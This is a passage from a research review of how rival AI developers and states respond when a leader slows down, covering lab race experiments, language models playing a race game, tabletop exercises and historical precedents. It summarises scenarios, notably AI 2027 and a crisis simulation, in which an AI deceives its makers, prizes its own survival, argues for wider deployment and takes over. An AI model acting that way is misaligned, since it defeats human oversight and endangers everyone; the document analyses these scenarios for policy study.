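| Follower safe, leader unsafe | 65% | 66% | 68% |

Suppose both players have been racing and the follower is one step behind. If the leader turns safe, the follower's chance of an unsafe move falls from 65% to 41%. But if the follower plays safe too, its chance of an unsafe move in the next round rises to 57% because it is still behind, or to 64% if it is two steps behind. A follower may therefore match a slowdown at first and then go back to racing because matching leaves it in second place.

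This loosely resembles Fudenberg and Koh's pacing strategy, in which a follower races until it draws level and then holds back, but the people in the experiment were far from reliably holding back once they were level. The table also rests on associations, because the experiment did not randomly assign leaders to turn safe, and several of the estimates behind it are imprecise.

A "safe" leader in this game still advances one step a round, which is two thirds of full speed. No player could pause completely, so the results are more relevant to slowing training than to halting it.

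The stakes were also small. The prize was £2, the same as the fixed fee for taking part, and bonuses were capped at £5. Each participant decided alone within two minutes, whereas a company's decision would involve far more money and pass through executives, investors and a board. A setback hurt only the player who suffered it, so the leader's caution did not protect the follower. Real followers that fear a shared disaster might be more willing to match that caution, though several of the race models suggest they might not.

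### Patent races in the laboratory

Experiments on patent races show followers behaving differently, because going faster costs money. Kassab and Xie (2025), in *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*, had 94 people play 470 races in pairs. In each round, a player could invest 0, 1 or 2 points at a cost of 0, 0.2 or 0.8, and the first to reach 16 points won a prize of 20. If both invested, each received an extra point, representing what firms learn from each other's research.

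In theory, a follower two or more points behind should give up at once, and the leader should then continue at low effort. The human followers gave up less readily. In the longer races, they invested 0.84 points a round on average, compared with 1.47 for leaders and 1.65 for players who were level. Players who started ahead still won about 95% of the time.

*Racing with uncertainty* (Zizzo, 2002) found a smaller difference between leaders and followers. Leaders didn't invest more than followers who were only moderately behind, and the race didn't turn into a monopoly as the gap widened. One likely reason is that investment had uncertain results in Zizzo's experiment, so a follower could hope for a lucky breakthrough, whereas each investment in Kassab and Xie's races produced a known amount of progress.

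In both patent-race experiments, a follower could catch up only by spending more. In the AI race experiment, a follower could go faster and raise its immediate income at the same time. A trailing AI developer has both options, so a rival's long lead might discourage it from paying for a larger training run but not from cutting safety tests.

Cooperation may also weaken towards the end of a race. Kassab and Xie describe an earlier experiment by Silipo (2005), in which players could choose to do their research jointly. Players who started level were more likely to cooperate, but they tended to stop cooperating as they neared the finish. If developers behave similarly, a matched slowdown would be easiest to start when they are close together and hardest to maintain when they think the decisive system is near.

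### Language models as players

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues had language models play the race from Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment. They compared seven models with the human players over the first five rounds.

| Player | Unsafe moves |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| Humans | 56% |
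| Three Gemini models | 73% to 83% |

GPT-5.4-nano's average was close to the human one, but the opponent's previous move, by far the best predictor of people's next choice, was of little use in predicting the model's. Claude Sonnet 5 resembled people in this respect, while GPT-5-nano's choices depended more on its position in the race. The maximum risk had made very little difference to people, but Claude Opus 5 made the unsafe choice almost every time when that risk was 10% and almost never when it was 90%.

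The models also varied much less than people did. Pham and colleagues sorted the sequences of moves into eleven common patterns and found human examples of all eleven, whereas every Claude Opus 5 sequence fit one of just two. Simulations in which copies of one model play all the developers could therefore miss the unusual rival that ignores a slowdown.

In races with three, four and five players, GPT-5-nano was unsafe 16%, 27% and 22% of the time, and GPT-5.4-nano 84%, 87% and 84%. Han and colleagues' model predicts that adding rivals has a steady effect, but neither GPT model showed one. The comparison is weak because adding players also changed the payoffs in each round.

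It is unclear how well the models understood the game. The main test of understanding used a different, smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out how a move would change the state of the race only 22% of the time. A model can therefore give a plausible answer in every round without working out how moves change the race.

Instructions affected the models much more than position did. When the prompt described a company's executive as very willing to take risks rather than very cautious, unsafe play rose by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. A developer that asked AI agents how to respond to a rival's slowdown could therefore get opposite advice from the same model, depending on how it described its own appetite for risk.

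## Tabletop exercises and strategic analyses of the follower's options

Players in a tabletop exercise can try anything the facilitator accepts, including theft, lobbying and treaties, whereas people in the race experiments could choose only between a safe and an unsafe move. Analysts of rivalry between states have written about the same options, mostly with China as the follower.

### What players have done

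In the exercise Intelligence Rising, participants play the United States, China and AI developers such as Alphabet, Microsoft and Baidu. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) draws on the experience of facilitators who oversaw 43 games in four years. Recurring themes included international agreements and challenges that tested whether they would hold. This is fair evidence that players look for a deal even in a race, but it doesn't show how often followers matched a leader's restraint. Players who know that an exercise is about the dangers of racing may also be more willing to make deals than real governments.

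The AI Futures Project runs a similar exercise. In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, Adler describes about a dozen people taking roles such as the US president, the president's chief of staff and the AI safety community. Adler played the AI, and a dice roll gave it values that put its own survival ahead of humanity's good. Each 30-minute round covers a few months, and AI advances at the pace set out in *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025), a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and surpass people at every cognitive task by the end of 2027.

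In one game in this format, the US government was far more worried and competent than the organizers expect it to be. It led an international agreement to pause, and humanity easily kept control. In another, China was the one far more worried and competent than expected, and it also refused to accept American dominance. The American side carried on as usual, and the AIs won easily. China had less computing power and less influence abroad than the United States, so it had nothing to offer a leader that didn't care about the danger. Even trading partners such as Brazil wouldn't support its proposal because they were afraid to oppose the United States. The game began only about nine months before superintelligence, and China might have done better if it had been bolder and pressed for a deal from the start.

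On this evidence, a leader that wants to stop can get a follower to stop too, but a follower can't get the leader to stop. However, the organizers decided in advance how worried each government was, which probably determined most of the outcome.

The RAND Corporation, a US research institute, examined how a leading country responds to news that a follower is racing to build AGI. In *Infinite Potential*, Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) report on six runs of a tabletop exercise in which participants advised the US president. The participants first learned from intelligence reports that China had decided to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company announced that it had reached AGI and asked for government support.

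Participants who worried more about falling behind than about threats to humanity wanted to speed up American work or obstruct China's. Those who worried more about safety would have given up some of the American advantage in return for an understanding with China. Both groups saw the same intelligence but disagreed about the danger and about whether the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage. Nobody played China, so the exercise can't show how a follower would have answered an American offer. It does suggest that a follower risks setting off a new sprint if it visibly pursues the leader, at least where the leader's advisers mainly fear losing.

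*AI 2027* and the AI Futures exercises are not independent evidence, because about 25 tabletop exercises informed the scenario and the scenario now sets the timetable for the exercises. Players who have months rather than years before superintelligence can hardly build a system for verifying a treaty, so a fast timetable makes racing look more natural than it might on a slower one.

### How much a follower can speed up

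A follower can try to catch up with the leader only if it has resources to spare. It can quickly move computing power from serving customers or safety work to capability work, but building a new data center takes much longer, and the chips may not be for sale.

Kokotajlo and colleagues expect computing power to be a tighter limit than talent. In their scenario, the fictional leading company, OpenBrain, has AI coders equivalent to 50,000 copies of the best human coder, each working at 30 times human speed. Yet its algorithms improve only four times as fast as before, because of other bottlenecks and diminishing returns. If they are right, hiring away the leader's researchers would help a follower less and less as AI takes over the research, and chips would matter more.

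In the scenario "AI 2027", the Chinese follower, DeepCent, accelerates without many new chips because China centralizes its existing computing power there. In mid-2026, China has 12% of the world's AI computing power, and DeepCent uses almost half of it, or about 6% of the world total. A year later, China's share has fallen to 10%, but DeepCent uses nearly all of it, so its own share has risen by about two thirds. China can't repeat this gain, and DeepCent still advances at only half of OpenBrain's pace afterwards, mainly because it lacks computing power.

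Those figures are forecasts from April 2025. Evidence from 2026 suggests that Chinese developers have fewer resources than American ones and that their access to chips depends on politics. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, cites estimates that the United States has more than ten times as many data centers as China, though definitions of a data center vary and the count doesn't reflect size. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, note that Washington has repeatedly loosened its export controls, for example by letting Nvidia ship H200 chips to China under certain conditions. Washington can tighten them again, so a Chinese developer planning a long pursuit can't be sure of its chip supply.

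A shortage of chips hasn't kept Chinese models from spreading. *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (Leavy, 2026) reports that people downloaded Qwen, a Chinese open-weight model (one that anyone can download and modify), three billion times in six months. But users can run a downloaded model on their own machines, so download counts are weak evidence of how fast its developer could train a stronger one.

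Some followers also depend on the leader's released models, which they can distil or use to find out which methods work. In Gan's two-country model, a follower six months behind owed most of its progress to the leader's discoveries. A leader may therefore slow such a follower by withholding its newest models.

In the earlier example, the leader was at 12 and the follower started at 9 and drew level after three months, one month before safety work caught up. Suppose now that the follower gains 0.4 points a month on its own and another 0.6 by copying, and that the leader has released nothing above 10.5. The follower reaches 10.5 after a month and a half, then slows to 0.4 points a month because it has nothing left to copy. It now takes five and a quarter months in total to draw level, so when safety work catches up after four months, the leader is still half a point ahead.

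A leader that pauses training but keeps releasing its best models does not protect itself from followers that copy them. Withholding the models means losing sales, and it also makes stealing them more attractive, especially to followers that rely heavily on copying.

None of this restrains an American follower much. It can buy the same chips as the leader and may already have discovered the same methods. An American follower is therefore likely to catch up faster than a Chinese one.

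### A sprint, a theft or a bargain

A follower is tempted to sprint when the leader's lead is short, but a long lead makes sprinting less worthwhile and other options more attractive. A follower that knows only how many months behind it is can misjudge whether the lead is short or long.

In August of *AI 2027*, DeepCent is two months behind OpenBrain. DeepCent's AI systems multiply the speed of its algorithmic research by 10. OpenBrain's multiplier was 10 in June and has reached 25. If it averaged 17 over those two months, OpenBrain made 34 months of ordinary progress, which DeepCent would need 3.4 months to match at its present speed. If OpenBrain then stopped completely, it would keep its lead for more than three months rather than two, or somewhat less if DeepCent's research sped up as its AI systems improved.

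Chinese leaders in the scenario don't expect research alone to close the gap. They consider stealing another model or acting against Taiwan, where the chipmaker TSMC still produces more than 80% of American AI chips. They also propose an arms control treaty to American diplomats, without success. OpenBrain's American rivals demand immediate regulation to slow OpenBrain down, but they are too late because the president already supports the company.

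A follower that plans to steal a leader's model must decide when to do it. In the AI 2027 scenario, Chinese intelligence expects in 2026 that it can steal a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, perhaps only once, because OpenBrain would notice and improve its security. China can steal the current model or wait for a better one, which may by then be too well protected to steal. Suppose that a theft now would gain six months and has a 60% chance of success, while a later one would gain nine months with a 35% chance. Stealing now is better, with an expected gain of 3.6 months compared with about 3.2 for waiting. A pause by the leader would further weaken the case for waiting, since the best available model would stop improving while security might continue to improve. A leader should therefore secure its models before it announces a pause.

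In *AI 2027*, China waits and steals the next model in February 2027. The U.S. president authorizes cyberattacks on DeepCent in retaliation, but by then China has disconnected much of its computing power from outside networks, and the attacks do little damage.

The scenario branches when OpenBrain's researchers find inconclusive evidence that their latest model is deceiving them. The main argument against a pause is that DeepCent is only two months behind.

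In one ending, OpenBrain races on. Its AI uses the competition with China to argue for ever wider deployment, and eventually kills everyone. In the other, an oversight committee of company and government representatives votes 6–4 to slow down. OpenBrain replaces a model that speeds up research 70-fold with a more transparent one that speeds it up 20-fold, and DeepCent rushes ahead. The president then effectively shuts down the AGI projects of the five leading American followers and has most of their computing power sold to OpenBrain. China still builds its own superintelligence, but Kokotajlo and colleagues give it less computing power than the American one, so the United States can strike a favorable deal with it.

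The slowdown therefore succeeds without any follower choosing to match it. OpenBrain can slow down because the government removes its domestic rivals and gives it their computers. A company that slowed down on its own could not count on the government doing either.

The scenario can't be used to estimate how likely these events are. Its writers say they are very uncertain, and at publication they thought 2027 was the most likely single year for AGI but expected it somewhat later on average. They also assumed that the model really was deceiving its makers, so racing had to end badly. Finally, they assumed that China's leader would commit the country fully to AI in mid-2026, which Rendall and colleagues doubt.

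### Sabotage and deterrence

Kokotajlo and colleagues expect a race to superintelligence between countries to end in war, a deal or "effective surrender". *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, describes another possibility, in which the threat of sabotage deters anyone from trying to dominate.

"Superintelligence Strategy" describes a form of deterrence called mutual assured AI malfunction, named after the mutual assured destruction of nuclear strategy. A state that believes a rival is about to gain overwhelming power through AI has good reason to stop the project. It could escalate from spying to covertly sabotaging training runs, openly attacking power plants and cooling systems, and finally bombing the data centers. If every state knows this, none should expect a bid for dominance to succeed, so each has less reason to make one. A follower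 that can credibly threaten sabotage therefore doesn't need to race.

In a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote, Hendrycks and colleagues also warn that officials who fear AI could still accept a double-digit risk of losing control of it if falling behind seemed worse, much as some in the Cold War preferred the risk of nuclear war to defeat.

For the threat to work, the follower has to recognize a bid for dominance in time. Rendall and colleagues observe that nobody can count AI capabilities the way they count missiles, and that attempts to measure them are often wrong. The sabotage also has to succeed, and analysts disagree about whether cyberattacks could stop a large project. Bombing data centers would be more reliable, but a threat to do so would be less credible. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine China or the United States starting a war with a nuclear power over activity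 that looks harmless, especially if leaders still think of superintelligence as science fiction. They add that this could change if a rival's AI were clearly improving itself very quickly, since the United States once risked nuclear war over missiles in Cuba rather than accept a strategic disadvantage.

Deterrence is weakest early on, when a follower could still act without losing much, and becomes credible only when a mistake would be most dangerous. If the follower also doubts that the leader can control its systems, it has a second reason to attack, because a loss of control would harm the follower too.

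A safety slowdown could remove the follower's motive for sabotage, but only if the follower can see it. Bauschard cites a 2025 warning by FP Analytics, the research arm of the magazine *Foreign Policy*, that if Beijing thought American companies were close to AGI, it might act against Taiwan or disrupt the companies' work before their advantage became permanent. Visibly giving up some of the lead reduces the danger of an attack, but it also gives the follower more reason to speed up its own work.

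### Conditions for cooperation

Threats are not the only way to keep a follower from exploiting a slowdown. Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield, in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), list five conditions under which developers are more likely to cooperate on safety instead of competing at its expense:

- high trust, meaning that each expects the others to cooperate
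- shared upside, meaning that each gains a lot if all cooperate
- low exposure, meaning that a developer loses little if it cooperates and the others don't
- low advantage, meaning that a developer gains little by exploiting the others' cooperation
- shared downside, meaning that each suffers if nobody cooperates.

Each condition corresponds to one part of the choice in a two-by-two game. Let a be a developer's payoff if both slow, b if it slows alone, c if it races alone and d if both race. In a stag hunt, slowing is the better choice if the chance that the rival will slow is above

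(d − b)/((d − b) + (a − c)).

Trust here is the chance a developer gives to its rival also slowing, and the other four conditions lower how high that chance must be for slowing to make sense. In Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's stag hunt, a developer gets 5 if both slow, 0 if it slows alone, 3 if it races alone and 1 if both race, so slowing requires a 33% chance that the rival will slow too. If slowing alone were worth 0.5, perhaps because the leader was far enough ahead to withstand a rival that kept racing, the required chance would fall to 20%. If racing alone were worth 2 instead of 3 and the other payoffs stayed the same, it would fall to 25%.

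Trust can't replace the other conditions, since it doesn't help in a prisoner's dilemma. Limits on a follower's speed are useful regardless of trust, because a follower short of chips, or cut off from the leader's newest models, gains less by exploiting a slowdown. It might then match a slowdown that it would otherwise have used to catch up.

The five conditions also help explain why domestic and international restraint differ. American companies face the same courts, customers and possible regulators, so they share more of the downside of an accident, and the government could punish a company that broke an agreement. The United States and China trust each other less and have no common enforcer.

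### The dispute over China

The argument that an American slowdown would hand the lead to China combines several claims, and critics reject different ones. Amodei accepts a version of it. According to Bauschard, he thinks democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party. If they slowed by more, those projects could pull ahead, take the risks that American companies were trying to prevent, and perhaps dominate democracies militarily.

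This turns an objection to any slowdown into a limit on its length. The limit may be too strict, because Gan's follower needed 12 months to close a six-month gap with a leader that had stopped, and Amodei's rule would allow a delay of only six months. But theft could erase the lead overnight, and a leader that used its whole lead to slow down would have none left for a later emergency.

Leavy thinks that even a limited slowdown concedes too much. He sees two ways to win, which are to reach superintelligence first or to own the open-weight models that everyone else builds on. He argues that China already leads in open-weight models and that Amodei's plan would stop American companies from competing there, because it would require tests before release and an owner who can withdraw a model that goes wrong. An owner can't withdraw an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. This is a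 serious objection to the release rules but a much weaker one to slower training, since a company that paused its next model could still release an older one.

People also disagree about whether China is trying to reach superintelligence first. Rendall and colleagues see neither the secrecy nor the technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race, and say that China does not obviously talk or act in public as if it were racing. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who says the story of such a race comes almost entirely from people and organizations linked to the United States, many of them in the technology industry. If they are right, China might not speed up to take advantage of an American slowdown, but its companies would still gain ground at their normal pace. However, public behavior can't rule out a hidden program, and Rendall and colleagues warn that China could start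 racing if it came to believe that the United States was racing.

Bauschard agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but asks what China would be leading in. One country could have the best model while the other put AI into more factories, vehicles and weapons. An advantage matters if it lets one side do something the other can't counter, such as disabling the other's infrastructure, and if it outlasts the next few releases. By that standard, losing first place for a few months might do little harm. The argument is weaker if AI soon begins to improve itself, because a few months could then be enough for one side to build a large and lasting advantage.

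Some supporters of racing want a long lead because they think AI is dangerous. The former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in 2024 that the United States should get far enough ahead to "cash in" part of its lead on safety when it mattered most. Rendall and colleagues reply that this assumes China would not attack first and that Washington would use the lead for safety. They see little sign that the Trump administration would. A government that raced to get a lead may also never decide that it has enough, because every month of lead looks too valuable to give up while the race lasts.

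The most direct reply to the claim that the United States must stay ahead is that a superintelligence outside human control would threaten Americans whichever country built it. Bauschard finds a contradiction in Amodei's essay, which warns that AI might escape human control but treats it as a controllable weapon when the subject is China. The shared danger is a reason for American restraint only if restraint makes a disaster less likely overall, which it might not if a less careful Chinese project took the lead.

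Suppose the United States is certain to win if it races, but with a 25% risk of disaster. If it slows down, the risk falls to 10% if it still wins, but China may overtake it and win with a 25% risk of disaster. Someone who cares only about avoiding disaster should favor slowing down unless China is certain to overtake the United States. Someone who considers a safe Chinese victory half as bad as a disaster should favor it only if the chance of being overtaken is below about 29%, and someone who considers the two equally bad only if it is below about 17%. People who agree on the risks can therefore still disagree about a slowdown because they differ in enmity, meaning how bad they consider a rival's safe victory. Both limits would be higher if the United States might lose the race even at full speed.

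An agreement could lower the leader's chance of being overtaken. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that the AI Futures Project called in July 2026 for a "verified slowdown" by the United States and China. Companies in several countries would continue to develop AI, but would take perhaps a decade to approach superintelligence instead of a single year. Thomas Larsen, who also co-wrote *AI 2027*, presented this as an alternative to a "really scary status quo".

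The proposal answers the objection that a slowdown would be one-sided, but only if each country can check on the other and accepts the inspections this requires. Rendall and colleagues consider verification a central problem that would get harder with time, because better algorithms may eventually let developers build superintelligence on widely available hardware, which inspectors of large data centers would miss. They think joint safety research could still help if such an agreement failed, since the first country to deploy superintelligence would be more likely to know how to control it. A follower could still catch up, but sharing safety methods would make that less dangerous.

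## How rivals responded to restraint in other fields

Drug companies, physicists, nuclear powers and molecular biologists have all had to decide what to do when a competitor stopped, went quiet or offered to hold back. Unlike the players in a tabletop exercise, they had a great deal at stake. But they faced different conditions from AI developers, and some of those differences suggest that AI developers would respond in the opposite way.

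| | Prize for being first | What rivals could see | Who was involved | Who would suffer the harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug trials, 1997–2014 | a patented market | when a project started and ended | many companies | patients and the company at fault |
| Fission research, 1939–1945 | a possibly decisive weapon | published papers and whatever spies supplied | a few laboratories, then four governments | mainly the enemy |
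| Nuclear tests, 1958–1961 | better weapons | large explosions, but not small underground ones | three governments, later four | everyone, through fallout |
| Recombinant DNA, 1974–1975 | scientific credit | published results | a small network of laboratories | possibly everyone |
| Frontier AI, 2026 | market leadership, perhaps military dominance | released models, but not training runs | a handful of companies | one developer or everyone, depending on the accident |

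### When a competitor's drug fails

Drug development offers unusually good data on how companies react when a rival stops a project, because companies have to register their trials and usually disclose when they end one. In *Trials and Terminations*, Krieger (2021) followed 10,639 projects that were in phase II trials between 1997 and 2014. Each project was a drug aimed at a particular disease, and phase II is usually the first serious test of whether a drug works in patients.

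Krieger estimated how likely a company was to end its own project in the six months after a competitor's failure. Krieger compared these projects with others of the same age, for the same disease, whose companies had received no such news.

| Competitor that failed | Change in the rate at which companies ended their own projects |
|---|---|
| Same disease, same biological mechanism | +109% |
| Different disease, same mechanism | +17% |
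| Same disease, different mechanism | no significant change |

When a drug fails, more of the market is left for other companies developing drugs for the same disease, which gives them a reason to continue. But if their drugs use the same mechanism, the failure also suggests that the mechanism doesn't work, and this clearly discouraged companies more than the larger market encouraged them. In 2018, for example, after Incyte announced that its cancer drug epacodastat had failed, NewLink Genetics stopped a trial of a similar drug and Bristol-Myers ended three. When the failed drug used a different mechanism, its failure encouraged companies to continue only where they had few other competitors.

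Companies ended about 1.2% of projects in an average quarter, so even at double that rate, roughly 95% were still running six months after the closest kind of failure. Krieger estimates that learning from competitors accounted for about 129 of the 2,550 terminations in the sample.

Krieger found no rise in terminations before the competitor's announcement, and the results were similar for projects too young to have finished their own trials. This is fairly convincing evidence that companies were reacting to the news, rather than stopping because their own similar drugs had independently failed at about the same time, but it doesn't show that they were right to stop.

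Leaders and followers reacted about equally. How much a company already knew mattered more, since those in phase III, the last stage of trials, didn't respond to phase II failures at all. The number of others still trying also mattered. After a failure in a different disease, terminations rose by 88% if few other projects with the same mechanism remained, but by only 16% if many did. Companies may have read their rivals' persistence as a good sign, or waited for more results.

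In AI, as in other fields, a setback matters most to rivals using the same method for the same purpose. Frontier developers train similar systems for similar customers, so they should take a real failure at the leading developer seriously. But if several others keep training, each may give less weight to the leader's decision to stop.

The comparison with drug development fails when the leader's AI system works but is dangerous, because regulators will keep an unsafe drug off the market, while a follower in AI may still be able to sell a dangerous system. Ending a drug project is also usually permanent, like the exits that produce the survivor's curse in Moscarini and Squintani's work, whereas a developer that slows AI work can speed up again.

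### The missing fission papers

In early 1939, physicists at Columbia University found that a uranium atom releases neutrons when it splits. Those neutrons might split more atoms in a chain reaction, and perhaps make a bomb possible. One of the physicists, Leo Szilard, wanted to keep such results from Nazi Germany. *Scientists with a secret*, Weart's 1976 history based on letters and interviews, describes how Szilard and his friends got the Columbia group to delay publication and then asked others to do the same.

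Leading physicists in Britain and a group in Washington agreed to hold back, but Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris, the closest rival, did not. Joliot and his colleagues thought that a bomb was many years away, if possible at all, and that they might lose credit and funding if they held back. They also doubted that everyone would comply, partly because the request came from two refugees rather than a leading American scientist. A mistaken press report had made it look as if American scientists had already announced the main result.

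The French also believed that laboratories everywhere were working on the problem, though according to Weart only Columbia was doing a similar experiment. A group that overestimates the number of its rivals will think restraint is hopeless even when one agreement would be enough.

Columbia then published too. The French followed in April with an estimate of how many neutrons each fission releases, which helped prompt official research in Britain and Germany. American physicists did not manage to restrict publication until June 1940, as France was falling. Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin persuaded journal editors to send him papers on fission before printing them, and within weeks a committee of physicists was holding back anything sensitive.

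The silence hid Enrico Fermi and Herbert Anderson's finding that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which makes it suitable for a reactor. German scientists wrongly concluded the opposite and relied on deuterium, a rare form of hydrogen that they never had enough of.

But the silence also made a Soviet physicist suspicious. In 1942 Georgy Flyorov, then serving in the air force, looked through foreign journals for work on fission. According to the Linda Hall Library, an American science library, he found that nobody in Britain, the United States or Germany had published on it for two years. The silence was probably less complete than that, because Breit's committee let harmless papers through. Flyorov concluded that the scientists who had stopped publishing were working on a bomb, and he wrote to Stalin urging him to start a Soviet program.

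The popular story that the letter started the Soviet bomb program is doubtful. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Georgy Flerov* says it is unclear whether Stalin ever saw it, although Flyorov also wrote to officials and to the physicist Igor Kurchatov. Högselius and Klüppelberg's *Bomb Geographies* credits intelligence reports with arousing the Kremlin's interest. The historian David Holloway agrees in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018). A British report explaining that a bomb was feasible reached Moscow in October 1941, but the security chief, Lavrenty Beria, suspected a trap. Stalin acted only after other intelligence arrived about German work.

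Stalin's modest order of September 28, 1942 gave the Academy of Sciences until the following April to report on whether a uranium bomb or uranium fuel was possible (*Decree No. 2352 cc of Ukrainian State Committee of Defence*, 1942, Wilson Center Digital Archive). In May 1945, when the Soviet bomb project employed perhaps a thousand people, Kurchatov and Beria asked for 400 more for the main laboratory. Two weeks after the United States bombed Hiroshima, Stalin made the bomb the country's highest priority. By 1951, Holloway says, the project involved more than 600,000 people.

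The Soviet Union therefore started only a small research program when it suspected that rivals were working on a bomb, and began to race once it had proof that they had succeeded. Holloway, in *New Light on Early Soviet Bomb Secrets* (1996), found that the later American decision to build a hydrogen bomb and the tests that followed each made the Soviet effort more urgent. The Soviet Union was also slow to react in 1942 because it was fighting for survival and had few people to spare, so a follower with idle resources might respond much faster to suspicion alone.

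The comparison is useful for AI because it shows that an expert can infer that something important is happening when a leader suddenly stops revealing what it normally would, even without learning any of the methods. It is a poor guide to how rivals respond to a real slowdown, because the physicists withheld their papers but kept working. It also points to a danger in pausing quietly, since a rival may think the leader is secretly speeding up. However, AI companies already keep much of their research to themselves, so a missing paper would now be much weaker evidence than it was in 1942.

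### The nuclear test moratorium

At the end of March 1958, the Soviet Union announced that it was unilaterally halting its nuclear tests. It had just finished a large series, so it gave up little by stopping. According to the National Security Archive, a research institute that publishes declassified documents, the announcement put Washington under great political pressure. But the United States and Britain went ahead with the tests they had planned for that summer, and the Soviet Union resumed testing at the end of September.

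Restraint became mutual only that autumn, when negotiations on a permanent ban opened in Geneva. The United States stopped testing on October 31, on the understanding that the Soviet Union would too, according to an American testing history in the archive of ICAAD, a human rights organization. The Soviet Union held two more tests in early November and then stopped. The three nuclear powers kept to the moratorium for almost three years without a treaty.

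Each side could detect the other's large explosions in the atmosphere. The United States had discovered the first Soviet test, in 1949, from radioactive debris, although Moscow had not announced it. Small underground tests were much harder to tell from earthquakes, so the negotiators argued about inspections. In March 1961 the Western powers offered to reduce annual inspections in each country from 20 to as few as 12, as the Australian prime minister, Robert Menzies, reported in *Statement by the Prime Minister*. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, regarded more than three a year as spying.

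The moratorium on nuclear tests caused suspicion even while the United States and the Soviet Union apparently kept to it, because nobody could rule out secret underground tests. The U.S. State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, a guide to declassified documents, records concern in Washington that the Soviet Union was already cheating. The American military wanted to resume testing, arguing that the moratorium was delaying new weapons. France, which had never joined, began testing in the Sahara in February 1960.

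On August 30, 1961, the Soviet Union announced that it would resume nuclear testing, and it began two days later. After three Soviet tests, President Kennedy ordered underground testing to resume, and the first American test took place on September 15. The United States didn't return to atmospheric testing until April 25, 1962, partly because Kennedy worried about public opinion and had to persuade Britain to let him use Christmas Island in the Pacific. By then the Soviet Union had completed a very large series that included a bomb of about 50 megatons, the largest ever tested.

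A Soviet negotiator, Semyon Tsarapkin, said that his country had resumed nuclear testing because the United States was ahead and could not be allowed to stay there. This public justification is weak evidence of the real motive, but it is what one would expect from a follower, since a freeze preserves the leader's lead. Kennedy's secretary of state, Dean Rusk, argued that it was only fair for the United States to continue its program after the Soviet breach. Britain was less eager. Moore's *The British Government, Nuclear Testing, and the Arms Race, 1961–1962* reports that the government's archives show great reluctance to resume, and no strong lobbying for tests from the military or atomic scientists.

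The test moratorium ended even though fallout harmed both sides. In its statement on resuming tests, which Bowdoin College's *Echoes of the Steppe* reproduces in part, the Soviet government acknowledged the dangers of fallout but considered them less important than defense. Fallout does limited damage to many people over many years, so it gave each side less reason to stop testing than a large risk of immediate disaster would have.

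The moratorium also shows a delay that is missing from models where firms retaliate as soon as they see a breach. The United States saw the Soviet tests immediately, but it took two weeks to resume testing underground and almost eight months to resume testing in the atmosphere. A country that prepares in secret gains from that delay even if it cannot hide its first test. A paused AI developer could face a similar delay in responding if it has released its computing power to customers or moved its researchers to other projects.

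In August 1963 the three powers signed a treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and underwater, where they could detect each other's tests fairly well. They left out underground tests because they still couldn't agree on inspections. The United States had proposed in February 1960 to start with a ban on atmospheric tests, and the Soviet Union had refused, according to Time's *Test Ban Chronology*. The treaty ended most of the fallout, but the arms race continued. That same month, American officials began preparing larger underground tests.

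An AI agreement that limited only what companies release could have the same result, with developers continuing to race internally. The comparison between the two cases is strongest on this point and weakest on detection, because a training run doesn't shake the ground or scatter debris. Even the small underground tests that negotiators disagreed over left more physical evidence than some AI research does.

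### The pause on recombinant DNA

Recombinant DNA is DNA joined together from different sources. In 1971 Paul Berg, a Stanford biochemist, planned to put genes from SV40, a monkey virus that can cause tumors in rodents, into a common gut bacterium. Other scientists feared that the bacteria might escape and spread cancer, so Berg postponed the experiment. He was a leader in the field and paused unilaterally, and the pause held for a while because hardly anyone else could do the work.

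In 1973 Stanley Cohen, also at Stanford, and Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco, published a much easier method, so Berg's restraint alone could no longer prevent much. In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues, including Cohen and Boyer, published a letter asking scientists everywhere to defer two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause tumors, to DNA that multiplies in bacteria.

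The pause lasted seven months. In February 1975, about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California. They agreed to let most of the work resume, with stricter containment for riskier experiments, and to keep postponing the most dangerous ones. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded much of the research, turned these principles into detailed guidelines in 1976.

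Berg and other organizers later said that scientists had universally observed the pause, and no breach by an academic laboratory has come to light. Nobody inspected the laboratories, so the evidence is mainly the participants' own word and the absence of forbidden results from journals. That absence is informative because scientists had to publish to get credit for being first, and publishing would have revealed the breach.

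Military scientists had no such need to publish. The Soviet Union sent scientists to Asilomar while secretly building up a biological weapons program that came to rely on genetic engineering. Scientists who worked openly complied with the deferral, but it is unknown whether the Soviet program did any of the deferred experiments during those seven months.

Scientists gave up little by observing the pause. It covered a narrow set of experiments and left them free to do other work with the new method. The people most likely to win the race had signed the letter, so followers who complied did not give the leaders time to get further ahead. Cohen also controlled a scarce input, a small ring of DNA called pSC101 that carried foreign genes into bacteria, and asked laboratories that wanted it to promise not to use it for the most worrying experiments. A scientist who defied the letter could have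 lost materials, funding and the respect of colleagues.

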